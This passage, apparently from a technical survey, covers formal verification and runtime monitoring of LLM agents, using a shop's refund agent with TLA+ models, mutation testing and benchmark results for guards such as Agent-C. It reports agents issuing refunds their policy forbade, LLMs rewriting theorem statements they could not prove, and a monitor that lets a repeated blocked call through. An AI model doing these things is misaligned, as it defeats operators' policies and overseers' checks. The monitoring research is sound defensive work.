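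Ramani and colleagues measured how often the whole procedure reaches the right verdict. The LLM reads a plan and writes a state machine for the model checker NuSMV, along with an LTL formula saying that the plan eventually reaches its goal. NuSMV then checks whether the plan is valid. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted plans that are valid) with recall (the share of valid plans that NuSMV accepts), was 96.3%. This score excludes the 6.87% of cases that produced no verdict. Counting those as wrong would lower accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%.

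Even a faulty translation into a formal model will often produce the right verdict, because there are only two possible verdicts. Ramani and colleagues found several formal models that passed the check but did not fully capture the plan's intent. When they asked GPT-5 to judge the plans directly, without a model checker, its F1 was 99.65%, slightly better than with the formal model.

Of the four studies, only the two on PDDL compare meanings, and none measures how well LLMs translate rules about the order of tool calls. Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Balyo and colleagues found lower error rates, but their LLMs worked in domains that somebody had already formalised.

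### Ways to test a specification

A simple way to test a specification is to list traces that it must accept or reject. For R1, it should accept a trace in which Ana identifies herself and the agent reads her order, and reject one in which the agent reads Ben's order instead. The faulty version of R1 accepts both. Traces that the specification must accept expose rules that are too strict, such as R2 with a strong next, which rejects every conversation that ends with a refund. Traces that it must reject can also expose a missing rule. For example, listing a refund to a stranger's account reveals that no formula forbids it. The shop's refunds manager can judge these traces without knowing any logic, but somebody has to think of them.

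Software can find some of them. Given two candidate formulas for R1 and a fixed set of customers and orders, a tool can search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For the two versions above, it could return "identify Ana, read Ben's order", and the manager only has to say whether this should be allowed. According to Dantas and colleagues, the translation tool NL2Spec queries the user when a requirement is ambiguous, while another method splits a complicated requirement into simpler parts before translating it. Both reduce errors, but neither guarantees that the final formula has the right meaning.

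The same search for a distinguishing trace also helps when two people or two LLMs independently derive formulas from the same English text. If the results differ, one of the two made a mistake or the text is ambiguous, but matching results can still contain the same mistake. In Planetarium, for example, different LLMs had the same tendency to add types. Two developers working from a text that doesn't mention accounts will probably both leave out the rule about accounts.

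A vacuity check tests whether a formula holds vacuously, meaning that one could replace some part of it with any other formula and it would still hold. To check R2, one replaces everything after the arrow with `false`. The result, `G(pay → false)`, is equivalent to `G ¬pay`, which means that the agent never pays a refund. If the model checker confirms this formula too, R2 held only because there were no refunds. Otherwise, it returns a trace containing a refund, which a person can inspect.

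A thorough vacuity check tests every part of the formula, not just whether the condition before the arrow is sometimes true. When the agent refuses everything, customers still make requests, so the condition in R3 is true on many traces. But R3 also holds without its `pay` part, as `G(request → F refuse)`, so refunds play no role in satisfying it. The check also has to consider all runs of the formal model together, because R2 holds vacuously, and harmlessly, in any single conversation about opening hours.

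A system can pass the vacuity check for R2 by paying one refund in one unusual case. The shop can require more by listing useful runs that must remain possible. For example, when a customer asks for a refund on a delivered order that hasn't been refunded, there must be a run in which the agent identifies her as the owner, reads the order and pays. The shop can find such a run by using the model checker to test the claim that none exists, since any counterexample is a run of this kind. CTL can express the stronger requirement that a refund remains reachable from every state in which the customer is still entitled to one. If the proof assumes the LLM can return anything, these checks show that the harness permits the refund, but testing is needed to find out whether the LLM will propose it.

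Another method is to break the system on purpose and check whether it still meets the specification. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes a check that the prover rejected each of 32 faulty variants of a program called SimpleMultiSigT3. This tested both the specification and the prover, which might itself have had bugs.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates the method for Dafny. The tool makes small changes to a program, such as swapping an operator or deleting a statement, and reports the changed programs, or mutants, that Dafny still verifies. In one example, a program should return every element that two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. Deleting the code that adds elements makes the program always return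 an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it. The fix is to change "if" to "if and only if" in the specification and add a matching loop invariant.

Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 programs, examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. Someone has to sort through the survivors because some changes have no effect on what the program does, and those mutants survive even if the specification isn't weak. Amaral and colleagues also describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that changes the specification instead of the program. If the program still satisfies a stricter specification, the original may have been too weak. IronSpec found two faulty specifications in 14 Dafny methods this way.

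Mutation can expose all three faults in the refund agent's specification. If the tools still prove R1 after one deletes the harness's comparison between the identified user and the order's owner, the formula doesn't require the user to own the order. If R1 to R3 still hold after one replaces every payment with a refusal, nothing in them requires the agent to pay. If no proof fails after one deletes the check on the receiving account, the specification lacks a rule about accounts. This last test is possible only if the developer wrote such a check, so deleting code can't reveal a requirement that both the code and the specification overlook.

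These tests are most useful before anyone spends time on a proof, and containment verification builds gates for the specification into its process.

### Whether verification only moves the error

A sceptic might say that verification achieves little if it only replaces mistakes in the code with mistakes in the specification. A wrong specification might even be worse than a bug, because people stop looking for mistakes once they have a proof. Amaral and colleagues cite some evidence for this view. A study by Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, and some of the faults came from incorrect or incomplete specifications.

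Computer Things discusses a critic's claim that there are bugs in most, perhaps all, of its author's collection of verified versions of leftpad, a function that pads text to a given width. The Lean version, for example, adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with several marks because it counts each mark as a separate character. The proofs are valid, but they concern the length of a string as the programming language defines it, while users care about how wide the text looks on the screen. That width is hard to specify formally because it depends on fonts and on Unicode, whose core specification has 1,243 pages.

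The usual reply is that a specification is much shorter than the code and that people can examine it separately. The refund agent's four rules take up four lines, plus the definitions of a few propositions, while the harness may have thousands of lines. Even if the developer is as likely to make a mistake in a line of logic as in a line of code, she has far fewer lines of logic to get right. The manager can settle what the rules should say by looking at a dozen traces. Once the rules are right, a proof covers every run, including those that a careful reader of the code could miss.

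But some specifications are long. The faulty variants for the SimpleMultiSig proof were made partly because its specification was long and used notation unfamiliar to programmers. Greenman and colleagues' results show that short formulas can also mislead. And a careful review does little good if the specification changes afterwards, for example because an LLM that can't prove a theorem rewrites the theorem's statement.

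The reply is convincing for rules like R1 and R2, which have short, exact formal versions and whose faults show up in example traces or mutants. It is much weaker for the rule about accounts, which nobody wrote down. The shop will most likely discover such a rule the way a shop that verifies nothing would, from a customer's complaint or from an employee who has seen refund fraud before.

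## Model checking the design of an agent system

Once the shop has set its rules, it can check a design against them before anyone writes the code. Someone describes the design as a state machine, and a model checker explores its states. A small example in TLA+, the language of Lamport's *Specifying Systems* (2002), illustrates this for R2, the rule that an order gets at most one refund.

### From a design to a state machine

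Suppose Ana has two chats open about order 1042, one on her phone and one on her laptop. Each chat has its own copy of the harness, called a worker here. When the LLM asks for a refund, the worker checks that the order hasn't already been refunded, then pays the refund.

```
EXTENDS Naturals
VARIABLES refunds, stage

Workers == {"A", "B"}
Calls   == {"identify_user", "read_order", "pay_refund", "refuse_refund"}

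Init == refunds = 0 /\ stage = [w \in Workers |-> "llm"]

Propose(w) ==
  /\ stage[w] = "llm"
  /\ \E c \in Calls :
       stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![w] =
                   IF c = "pay_refund" THEN "check" ELSE "llm"]
  /\ refunds' = refunds

Check(w) ==
  /\ stage[w] = "check"
  /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![w] = IF refunds = 0 THEN "pay" ELSE "llm"]
  /\ refunds' = refunds

Pay(w) ==
  /\ stage[w] = "pay"
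  /\ refunds' = refunds + 1
  /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![w] = "llm"]

Next == \E w \in Workers : Propose(w) \/ Check(w) \/ Pay(w)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<refunds, stage>>

AtMostOnce == refunds <= 1
```

A state gives each variable a value. `refunds` counts the refunds paid for the order, and `stage` records whether each worker will next wait for the LLM, check or pay. `Init` describes the starting state. `Propose`, `Check` and `Pay` describe steps by relating the values before a step to the values after it, which are marked with a prime. The symbols `/\`, `\/` and `\E` mean "and", "or" and "there is". `Next` lets either worker take any step that its stage permits, so the two workers' steps can interleave in any order.

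The LLM appears only in the line `\E c \in Calls`. It can propose any call from the list, and each choice gives a permitted step, so the formal model assumes nothing about which call the LLM will choose. The formal model can leave out the calls' arguments because there is only one order here. With several orders, the LLM would also freely choose an order number from a small set, which should include a number that matches no order.

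The last part of `Spec` requires every step either to satisfy `Next` or to leave both variables unchanged. A step that leaves them unchanged is called a stuttering step. TLA+ allows stuttering steps because a real system does many things that a formal model omits, such as the LLM writing a reply. In this example, a call to `read_order` is also a stuttering step, since it changes neither variable. Stuttering steps also make it possible to compare this description with a more detailed one, which is the basis of refinement.

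Because stuttering can go on forever, `Spec` doesn't guarantee that anything ever happens, and a liveness property such as R3 would fail. The usual remedy is a fairness condition, which requires that a step that stays possible eventually happens. This is reasonable for `Check` and `Pay`, as long as the shop's servers keep running. It would be a mistake for `Propose`, because it would amount to assuming that the LLM eventually requests a refund. Fairness in TLA+ concerns only steps that change a variable, and `pay_refund` is the only call that changes one here.

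### How TLC finds the double refund

According to *TLC Model Checker*, a page of the TLA+ Wiki, the model checker TLC searches breadth-first. It generates the initial states and checks the invariant in each. Then it goes through the states in the order it found them, computes every state that `Next` allows after each one, checks the new states, and records which state each came from. If a state violates the invariant, TLC follows these records back to an initial state and prints a shortest path as the counterexample.

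In this example, 15 states lie within five steps of the start, and all satisfy `AtMostOnce`. The sixth step leads to a violation:

| Step | Action | Worker A's stage | Worker B's stage | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | `llm` | `llm` | 0 |
| 1 | A's LLM proposes `pay_refund` | `check` | `llm` | 0 |
| 2 | B's LLM proposes `pay_refund` | `check` | `check` | 0 |
| 3 | A checks: unpaid | `pay` | `check` | 0 |
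| 4 | B checks: unpaid | `pay` | `pay` | 0 |
| 5 | A pays | `llm` | `pay` | 1 |
| 6 | B pays | `llm` | `llm` | **2** |

Both LLMs behaved reasonably, since each passed on a request from the customer. The fault is in the gap between checking and paying, which lets both workers check before either pays. If each chat asks for one refund, the workers' steps can interleave in 20 ways, and the customer is paid twice in 12 of them.

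The correction merges the two steps into one:

```
CheckAndPay(w) ==
  /\ stage[w] = "check"
  /\ refunds' = IF refunds = 0 THEN 1 ELSE refunds
  /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![w] = "llm"]

Next == \E w \in Workers : Propose(w) \/ CheckAndPay(w)
```

The design now has only eight reachable states, and `AtMostOnce` holds in all of them. It doesn't hold vacuously, because the design can still issue a refund. If the developer checks the false invariant `refunds = 0`, TLC returns a two-step counterexample in which the LLM proposes a refund and the worker pays it.

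The developer still has to build a step that is as indivisible as `CheckAndPay`. A database can check that an order is still "unpaid" and change it to "refunded" in one operation, but the payment provider moves the money outside the database. If the worker marks the order as refunded and crashes before sending the payment, the customer gets nothing. If another worker resends the payment after a crash, the customer may be paid twice, unless the provider recognises the repeated request. Adding a crash step and a separate provider to the formal model would let TLC check these cases.

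### Designs with several agents

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TLC on groups of three to seven agents that share resources and exchange messages. An LLM writes a protocol from a task description in PlusCal, an algorithm notation that a program translates into TLA+. The protocol contains an `either/or` branch wherever an agent makes a decision, and TLC explores both sides. For example, if a reviewing agent may approve a draft or ask for changes, TLC checks both outcomes, even if the LLM would almost always approve. When TLC finds a counterexample, the LLM uses it to repair the protocol.

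All 48 protocols eventually passed, 30 of them at the first attempt and the rest within four repairs. In one task, seven agents wrote a survey paper together. TLC found a deadlock in which a coordinating agent stopped before another agent had finished its revisions, which left other agents stuck as well. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation. Every check took less than a minute.

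TLC checked only for faults in coordination, such as deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and messages left unread when the agents finished. It didn't check any liveness property or whether the agents do the task well. To keep the search finite, Xia and colleagues limited the length of each message queue. They made the limit an invariant, so TLC reports any run that would exceed it instead of silently leaving the run out.

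They also ran the protocols with real LLMs. With unrepaired protocols, 31.1% of runs ended in a deadlock or an endless loop, compared with 14.1% with the verified ones. The verified designs contained no deadlocks, but runs could still fail because the agents received the protocol in their prompts and didn't always follow it. A monitor rejected messages and locks that the protocol didn't declare, but it didn't enforce the order of the steps.

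### Protocols that connect agents and tools

The refund agent runs entirely in the shop's own code, but many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or hand tasks to other agents through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). A fault in the text of such a protocol could affect everyone who implements it correctly. AgentRFC is a framework for finding these faults. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), it states eleven security principles as TLA+ invariants. A tool called AgentConform extracts the binding clauses from the protocol documents and model-checks the TLA+ model built from them.

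For MCP, the researchers extracted 37 clauses from eight documents. They recorded the source of each clause and whether it uses "must", "should" or "may", so that anyone can trace a step in the formal model back to the text. The formal models contain three kinds of steps: those the protocol allows, harmless events such as an expired login, and actions of an attacker. The researchers check each invariant in a separate TLC run because TLC would otherwise stop at the first violation. They also label each invariant as required by the protocol, recommended by it, or not mentioned in it. Without the labels, a missing protection that the researchers would merely like to see could look like a breach of the standard.

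A counterexample may still be an artifact of the formal model. For example, if the model of the shop's payment provider leaves out that the provider ignores repeated requests, TLC will report a double refund that can't happen. AgentRFC has a category for such cases, in which the formal model contains an assumption that the documents don't support. Another category is for cases where the documents are too ambiguous to settle the matter. The remaining categories are for weaknesses in the protocol's text, in an implementation or in both.

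AgentConform turns the counterexample into a test of whether real software has the same weakness. It translates each TLA+ step into a call to the protocol's software kit, runs the calls, and checks the invariant on the result. The researchers ran 42 tests against the standard kits of two protocols and some official reference servers. For MCP, some of these tests search the source code for missing safeguards instead of replaying a trace. The researchers are withholding the detailed results until they have informed the affected developers. A successful replay would be strong evidence of a real fault, but a failed one would be much weaker evidence of safety, since the software might still be vulnerable to a slightly different sequence.

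AgentRFC also examines combinations of protocols. For example, if a program connects a protocol that requires a customer's consent before a payment to one that has no consent step, a payment request may arrive through the second protocol and bypass the consent check, even though both protocols work as specified. AgentRFC formally models five such combinations and defines 21 invariants for them. TLC found violations of 20, none of which would have appeared in a check of a single protocol. All five invariants failed for the combination in which one tool server forwards requests to another, which the researchers consider the most widely deployed.

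These 20 violations reveal a gap in the standards, but they are weak evidence of how many deployed systems are vulnerable, because a careful developer could add the missing checks. No protocol specifies the connecting program, so the researchers had to assume what it does and what an attacker can do to it. The formal models are also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. *InterSAGE* accepts the diagnosis but proposes a different remedy, in which an agent that delegates a task passes on a cryptographic credential whose permissions can only shrink with each delegation.

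### Workflow graphs and recorded traces

Writing TLA+ takes time and practice, but some agent frameworks already contain a simple state machine. In these frameworks, the developer defines the agent as a graph whose nodes are LLM calls, tools or human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks and checks it before deployment. Some checks need only the graph, such as the check for nodes with no way out. To check a temporal rule, the tool turns the rule into an automaton and explores all reachable pairs of a node and an automaton state. If a pair violates the rule, the tool prints the path that leads to it.

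The search is fast because the number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states. It took at most 24 pairs in the 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues tested. Five of these workflows had structural defects, and ten lacked a human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows and deliberately included defects, so these counts don't measure how common such defects are in practice.

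If the tool finds no violations, that result covers every path through the graph, provided that the tool extracted the graph correctly. One weakness is that it identifies a human approval step in the LangGraph framework by the word "human" in its name. It can also raise false alarms, because it treats every branch as one that can be taken. This would be a serious problem for the refund agent, whose graph is a single LLM node with edges to four tools and back. That graph always contains a direct path to `pay_refund`, even if the harness blocks the call until somebody has approved it.

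The rule language also has no operators for the past, so it can't express R1 directly. For a rule of the form `a -> F b`, which looks like "if `a`, then eventually `b`", the automaton reports a violation only when `a` happens again before `b`. R3 would therefore not be violated if a customer asked once and never got an answer. One of the example policies, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is meant to ensure that somebody approves each deployment, but it allows the approval to come afterwards or, for the last deployment, not at all.

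*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also describes the LLM as a free choice inside a state machine. However, its experiments apply LTL formulas to traces that the agent has already produced, so they don't cover runs that didn't occur. The best version reached an accuracy of 86.67% on 15 artificial scenarios. Checking simple conditions before and after each action, without temporal logic, reached 80%. The gap is one scenario and is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The version that monitors the agent during the run scored 6.67%. *AgentVerify* recommends combining the two versions but reports no score for the combination. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

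### Small instances and large state spaces

TLC can explore a specification only after the user chooses concrete values for its parameters. In a course example from Merz (2025), *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+*, these are the producers, the consumers and the buffer size of a shared queue. A clean result for two workers doesn't rule out a fault that occurs only with three or more. In practice, many design faults show up in very small instances, as the double refund does, but this isn't guaranteed.

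Choosing larger numbers soon makes the check much slower. The corrected refund design has 8 states with two workers, 2,048 with ten and about two million with twenty, because each additional worker doubles the number of states. This growth is called state explosion. The developer can sometimes avoid it by telling TLC that the workers are interchangeable. Then only the number of workers at each stage matters, and twenty workers need just 42 states. But agents with different roles aren't interchangeable, and long plans also add states. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while some coding tasks take hundreds.

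Another model checker, Apalache, translates the steps and the property into logical constraints so that an automatic solver can reason about whole sets of states instead of listing them one by one (*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, 2026). This can help when the variables have many possible values. However, Apalache usually explores only a limited number of steps, so it can miss a violation that takes more steps to occur.

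Covering every size requires a proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an environment in which LLM agents use TLC and Apalache to test an idea quickly and the TLA+ proof system to prove it. One of the tests starts the model checker in every state that satisfies a proposed invariant, including states the system could never reach, and looks for a single step that breaks the invariant. If no such step exists and the invariant holds in the initial states, it always holds. `AtMostOnce` passes this test in the corrected design because `CheckAndPay` raises `refunds` only from 0 to 1 and `Propose` doesn't change it. This argument doesn't depend on the number of workers, so it holds for any number of them.

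Even a proof for all sizes covers only the design. If the developer later writes the check and the payment as two separate database operations, TLC's result for `CheckAndPay` remains true, but the shop can pay twice. Finding such differences requires comparing the design with the real code, for example by trace validation.

### Free choice or estimated probabilities

When the LLM's next call is modeled as a free choice, without probabilities, TLC reports that the LLM *can* make a call even if that call is very unlikely. Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step and computes how likely a violation is. Suppose the shop estimates from its logs that, before the LLM has identified a customer, it calls `identify_user` next 95% of the time and `read_order` 1% of the time. The other 4% of the time, it does something else and is then in the same position as before. The probability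 x that it reads the order before identifying the customer satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.04x, so x is about 1.04%.

Dantas and colleagues describe two systems that work in this way. ProbGuard uses recorded traces to build a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on every step, and warns of violations before they happen. It reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in a test with household agents. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process, in which some steps are free choices and others have probabilities, while the agent runs. A shop could therefore treat the LLM's calls as free choices and still estimate how often a network connection fails.

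The probabilities of the LLM's own choices are hard to justify. A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, but an LLM's next call depends on the whole conversation. Two conversations in the state "not identified" may carry very different risks if one customer is trying to trick the agent. The estimates may also change whenever the shop edits its instructions or switches LLMs.

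Plain testing has a similar limit. Suppose the shop runs the agent 1,000 times and sees no violation. If the true probability of a violation is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. At 100,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean about 300 violations a month. To lower the bound to one in a million, the shop would need about three million runs without a violation.

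The bound also doesn't cover customers who try to get two refunds, since they will write messages the shop didn't think of and can keep trying until something works. Free choice is therefore usually the better assumption for a rule that the harness can enforce. Probabilities are more useful for questions the harness can't settle, such as how often the agent refuses a refund it should have paid.

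## Checking temporal requirements while the agent runs

With a monitor, the harness can enforce R1 and R2 whatever the LLM proposes. Building a monitor from a formula is mostly routine. Published experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether the agent still gets its work done when the monitor rejects some of its calls.

### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor can avoid storing the whole trace by rewriting the formula after each event into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For order 1042, R2 is `G(pay → Xw G ¬pay)`. Any event other than a refund leaves this formula unchanged. After a refund, it becomes `G ¬pay`, because the agent must never refund this order again. A second refund turns it into `false`, which no continuation can satisfy, so the trace is now a bad prefix. These three formulas are the monitor's states. Rewriting any LTLf formula this way produces finitely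 many formulas, counting equivalent ones as one, though a long formula can produce a great many.

Operators about the past are simpler. For `O ident` in R1, the monitor only needs one bit, which records whether the identification has happened.

With many customers and orders, the monitor keeps sets instead. R1 needs the set of users identified in this conversation, and R2 the set of orders refunded in any conversation. Suppose order 1042 belongs to Ana and order 1077 to Ben:

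| Proposed call | Identified users | Refunded orders | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order(1042)` | none | none | reject (R1) |
| `identify_user(ana@example.com)` | none | none | allow; the result is Ana |
| `read_order(1042)` | Ana | none | allow |
| `read_order(1077)` | Ana | none | reject (R1) |
| `pay_refund(1042)` | Ana | none | allow |
| `pay_refund(1042)` | Ana | 1042 | reject (R2) |

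Three of the six calls run. The recorded trace is an identification, a read and a refund, and it satisfies both rules even though the LLM requested three calls that would have broken a rule.

The monitor must allow or block a call before it runs, but the result is available only afterwards. In the second row, the monitor can't add Ana to the set until `identify_user` has found her. For a refund, however, it should add the order to the set before it sends the payment and remove it only if the payment provider confirms that the payment failed, because the money may have moved even if the provider doesn't reply.

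### Rejecting, asking again or stopping

The developer also has to choose what happens after a violation. In AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez define four responses. "Tolerate" logs the violation and runs the call. "Block-and-warn" rejects the call and tells the LLM why, so that it can try something else. "Soft-block" does the same but ends the run after a set number of violations, and "hard stop" ends the run immediately.

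Under block-and-warn, if the LLM's next call is identical to the rejected one, the monitor treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. This exception matters for R2 because an LLM that repeated `pay_refund(1042)` in the last row of the table would pay Ana twice. Block-and-warn may be acceptable for a rule of good practice, such as searching before answering, but it doesn't guarantee that the LLM follows the rule.

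Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For instance, if the shop's harness stops after the payment but before the audit entry, an employee has to repair the records.

### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, rejects the call and asks again. Developers write its rules in a small language with five predicates. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. `Forall` puts a condition on every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition. Developers can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". In this language, R1 would look like this:

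```
before(
  read_order(order=o), True,
  f:identify_user(email=.*),
  output(f) != "not found" && state(owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The rule applies to every order `o`, as `True` indicates. It requires an earlier successful lookup `f` that returned the order's owner. Within one conversation, R2 negates a `Seq` with two refunds for the same order.

The `state` construct reads the tools' stored data through functions that the tools' developers supply. It can express rules that can't be checked from the trace alone, including the shop's fourth rule, about the receiving account. Kamath and colleagues describe a test in which a simulated customer demands a refund to her PayPal account for an order she paid for by credit card. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to an employee.

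However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the stored data. Ana's two chats break this assumption, so the shop would still need to make the check and the payment a single step, as in `CheckAndPay`.

Agent-C doesn't build an automaton. It keeps the trace and translates each rule into first-order logic, with variables for positions in the trace. Leaving out the test for a failed lookup, R1 becomes:

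`∀t (tool(t) = read_order → ∃t′ < t (tool(t′) = identify_user ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t))))`

It also turns the trace so far, including the proposed call, into a list of facts, such as `tool(0) = read_order`. The solver Z3 then checks whether the rules and the facts can all be true together. If the agent reads the order at position 0, they conflict, because there is no earlier position for the lookup. The check requires only that at least one continuation of the trace be acceptable. Requiring every continuation to be acceptable would be too strict, since almost any trace could still go wrong later.

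When an LLM's weights are open, Agent-C intervenes while the LLM generates a tool call. It uses a grammar for tool calls to identify where the tool's name and each argument begin and end. The LLM first generates the name, then the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes it and has the LLM generate it again. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the stored data it needs and queries the solver. Unless the solver confirms that the call is acceptable, Agent-C deletes the whole call and resamples, with a penalty against generating the same violation again. Agent-C therefore also rejects the call if the solver exceeds its two-minute limit.

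This method needs the probability of every possible next token, which commercial providers don't reveal, so it doesn't work with closed LLMs. For those models, Agent-C checks each call after the LLM finishes it and resends the entire prompt if the call fails. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the open-weight Qwen3-8B. On the retail tasks, the agent completed 36.5% when Agent-C checked only finished calls, compared with 42.1% with the first method, and used 600 output tokens per call to Agent-C instead of 359. The agent broke no rules with either method.

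After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C calls `emit_error` instead, a tool that only records an error message. The message appears in the LLM's next prompt, and the LLM can then, for example, ask the customer for her email address.

When the LLM writes a reply without a tool call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and queries the solver once more. If an `After` rule still requires a call, the session ends in an error state. So Agent-C can detect an unmet obligation such as R3 but can't make the agent fulfil it.

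Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C returns keeps a compliant trace compliant. The algorithm returns a call only if the solver has just accepted it or if it is `emit_error`, which no rule may mention. By induction, every run that ends without the error state obeys the rules. The proof assumes the rules are consistent, because otherwise even the empty trace violates them.

### What the τ-bench results test

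In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published results from testing the agents on 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks and 34 adversarial ones they wrote themselves, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility, the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking a policy, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

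They also compared Agent-C with two other guards on open-weight LLMs: DynaGuard, the LLM judge from the Sofia Li case, and AgentSpec, whose hand-written rules each have a trigger, a condition and a response. On the ordinary tasks, the results in per cent were:

| LLM | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
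| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

Weighting these figures by the number of tasks gives utilities somewhat below the headline ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches 66.1% without Agent-C and 69.3% with it, while GPT-5 reaches 61.0% without it and 64.3% with it. Each model still gains about three points.

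The column of 100s was expected, because Agent-C checks every call against the rules before it runs, and the theorem excludes violations in any run that ends normally. If the later analysis of the traces applies the same rules, a lower score would have revealed a bug in the program or an obligation the agent left unmet. An agent that could only call `emit_error` would also break no ordering rule. The experiment therefore mainly tests utility, which no theorem guarantees.

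The utility results are good but uneven, with the largest gains for the weaker LLMs, whose unguarded runs broke the rules most often. Some gain is plausible because a run that completes the task but breaks a rule doesn't count towards utility, and a rejected call gives the LLM another chance to do the task properly. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison depends partly on how well they used a competitor's language.

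The adversarial tasks show why a shop might want a guard even with a strong LLM. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 13 of the 17 retail tasks, and in five it gave the customer something the policy forbade. With Agent-C, it never did either. However, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

Full conformance also guarantees less for rules about consent. To check that a customer has agreed to a change, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the customer's approval. Agent-C can verify that this call came before the change, but it relies on the LLM to determine whether the customer agreed.

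### Scoring and training with the same rules

A monitor gives only a yes or no, which is of little use for comparing two agents that both break some rules. AgentLTL therefore also computes a score from the completed trace. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the agent did not break. For example, if R1 has weight 3 and R2 has weight 1, an agent that breaks only R2 scores 0.75.

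Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open-weight LLMs on twelve artificial procedures, such as "process every item in a list, then add up the results". The tools had names like `tool_a` and did simple arithmetic, so that an LLM couldn't guess the procedure from their names. Without enforcement, the average compliance scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. The LLMs usually chose the right tools and arguments, and lost most of their score by making calls in the wrong order. Compliance scores often differed from the rate of correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time with a compliance score of only 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 but was right only 43% of the time.

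Block-and-warn raised the scores of five LLMs, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered the scores of two that had done well without it. Soft-block lowered the scores of three. Unlike the ordering rules in Agent-C, many AgentLTL rules require calls to happen, so ending a run early leaves them unmet. A monitor can't enforce such rules, which is why the scores stay below 1 even with enforcement.

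The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. Compliance made up half of the reward, and the right answer and similarity to a reference trace made up a quarter each. On two procedures held out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. Because the reward had three parts, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score, and it used only one small LLM. The trained LLM still broke many rules, so training can't replace the monitor, but it might leave the monitor with fewer calls to reject.

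In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used a rule requiring every name in an answer about a code repository to have appeared in a tool's output. When they told the LLMs to answer only from evidence, more answers passed, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which satisfy the rule vacuously because they contain no names.

### The verifier tax

Agent-C's results suggest that enforcement helps an agent complete its tasks. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reach a much less favorable conclusion on the same benchmark. They ran two open-weight LLMs, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with and without a verifier that could reject calls. In one setting, the verifier caught 94.1% of the non-compliant calls the agent proposed, but in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without a violation.

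It is tempting to conclude that blocking unsafe calls made the agents useless. Their own figures, in per cent of tasks, don't support this:

| LLM and domain | Complete, no verifier | Complete and safe, no verifier | Complete, with verifier | Complete and safe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
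| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
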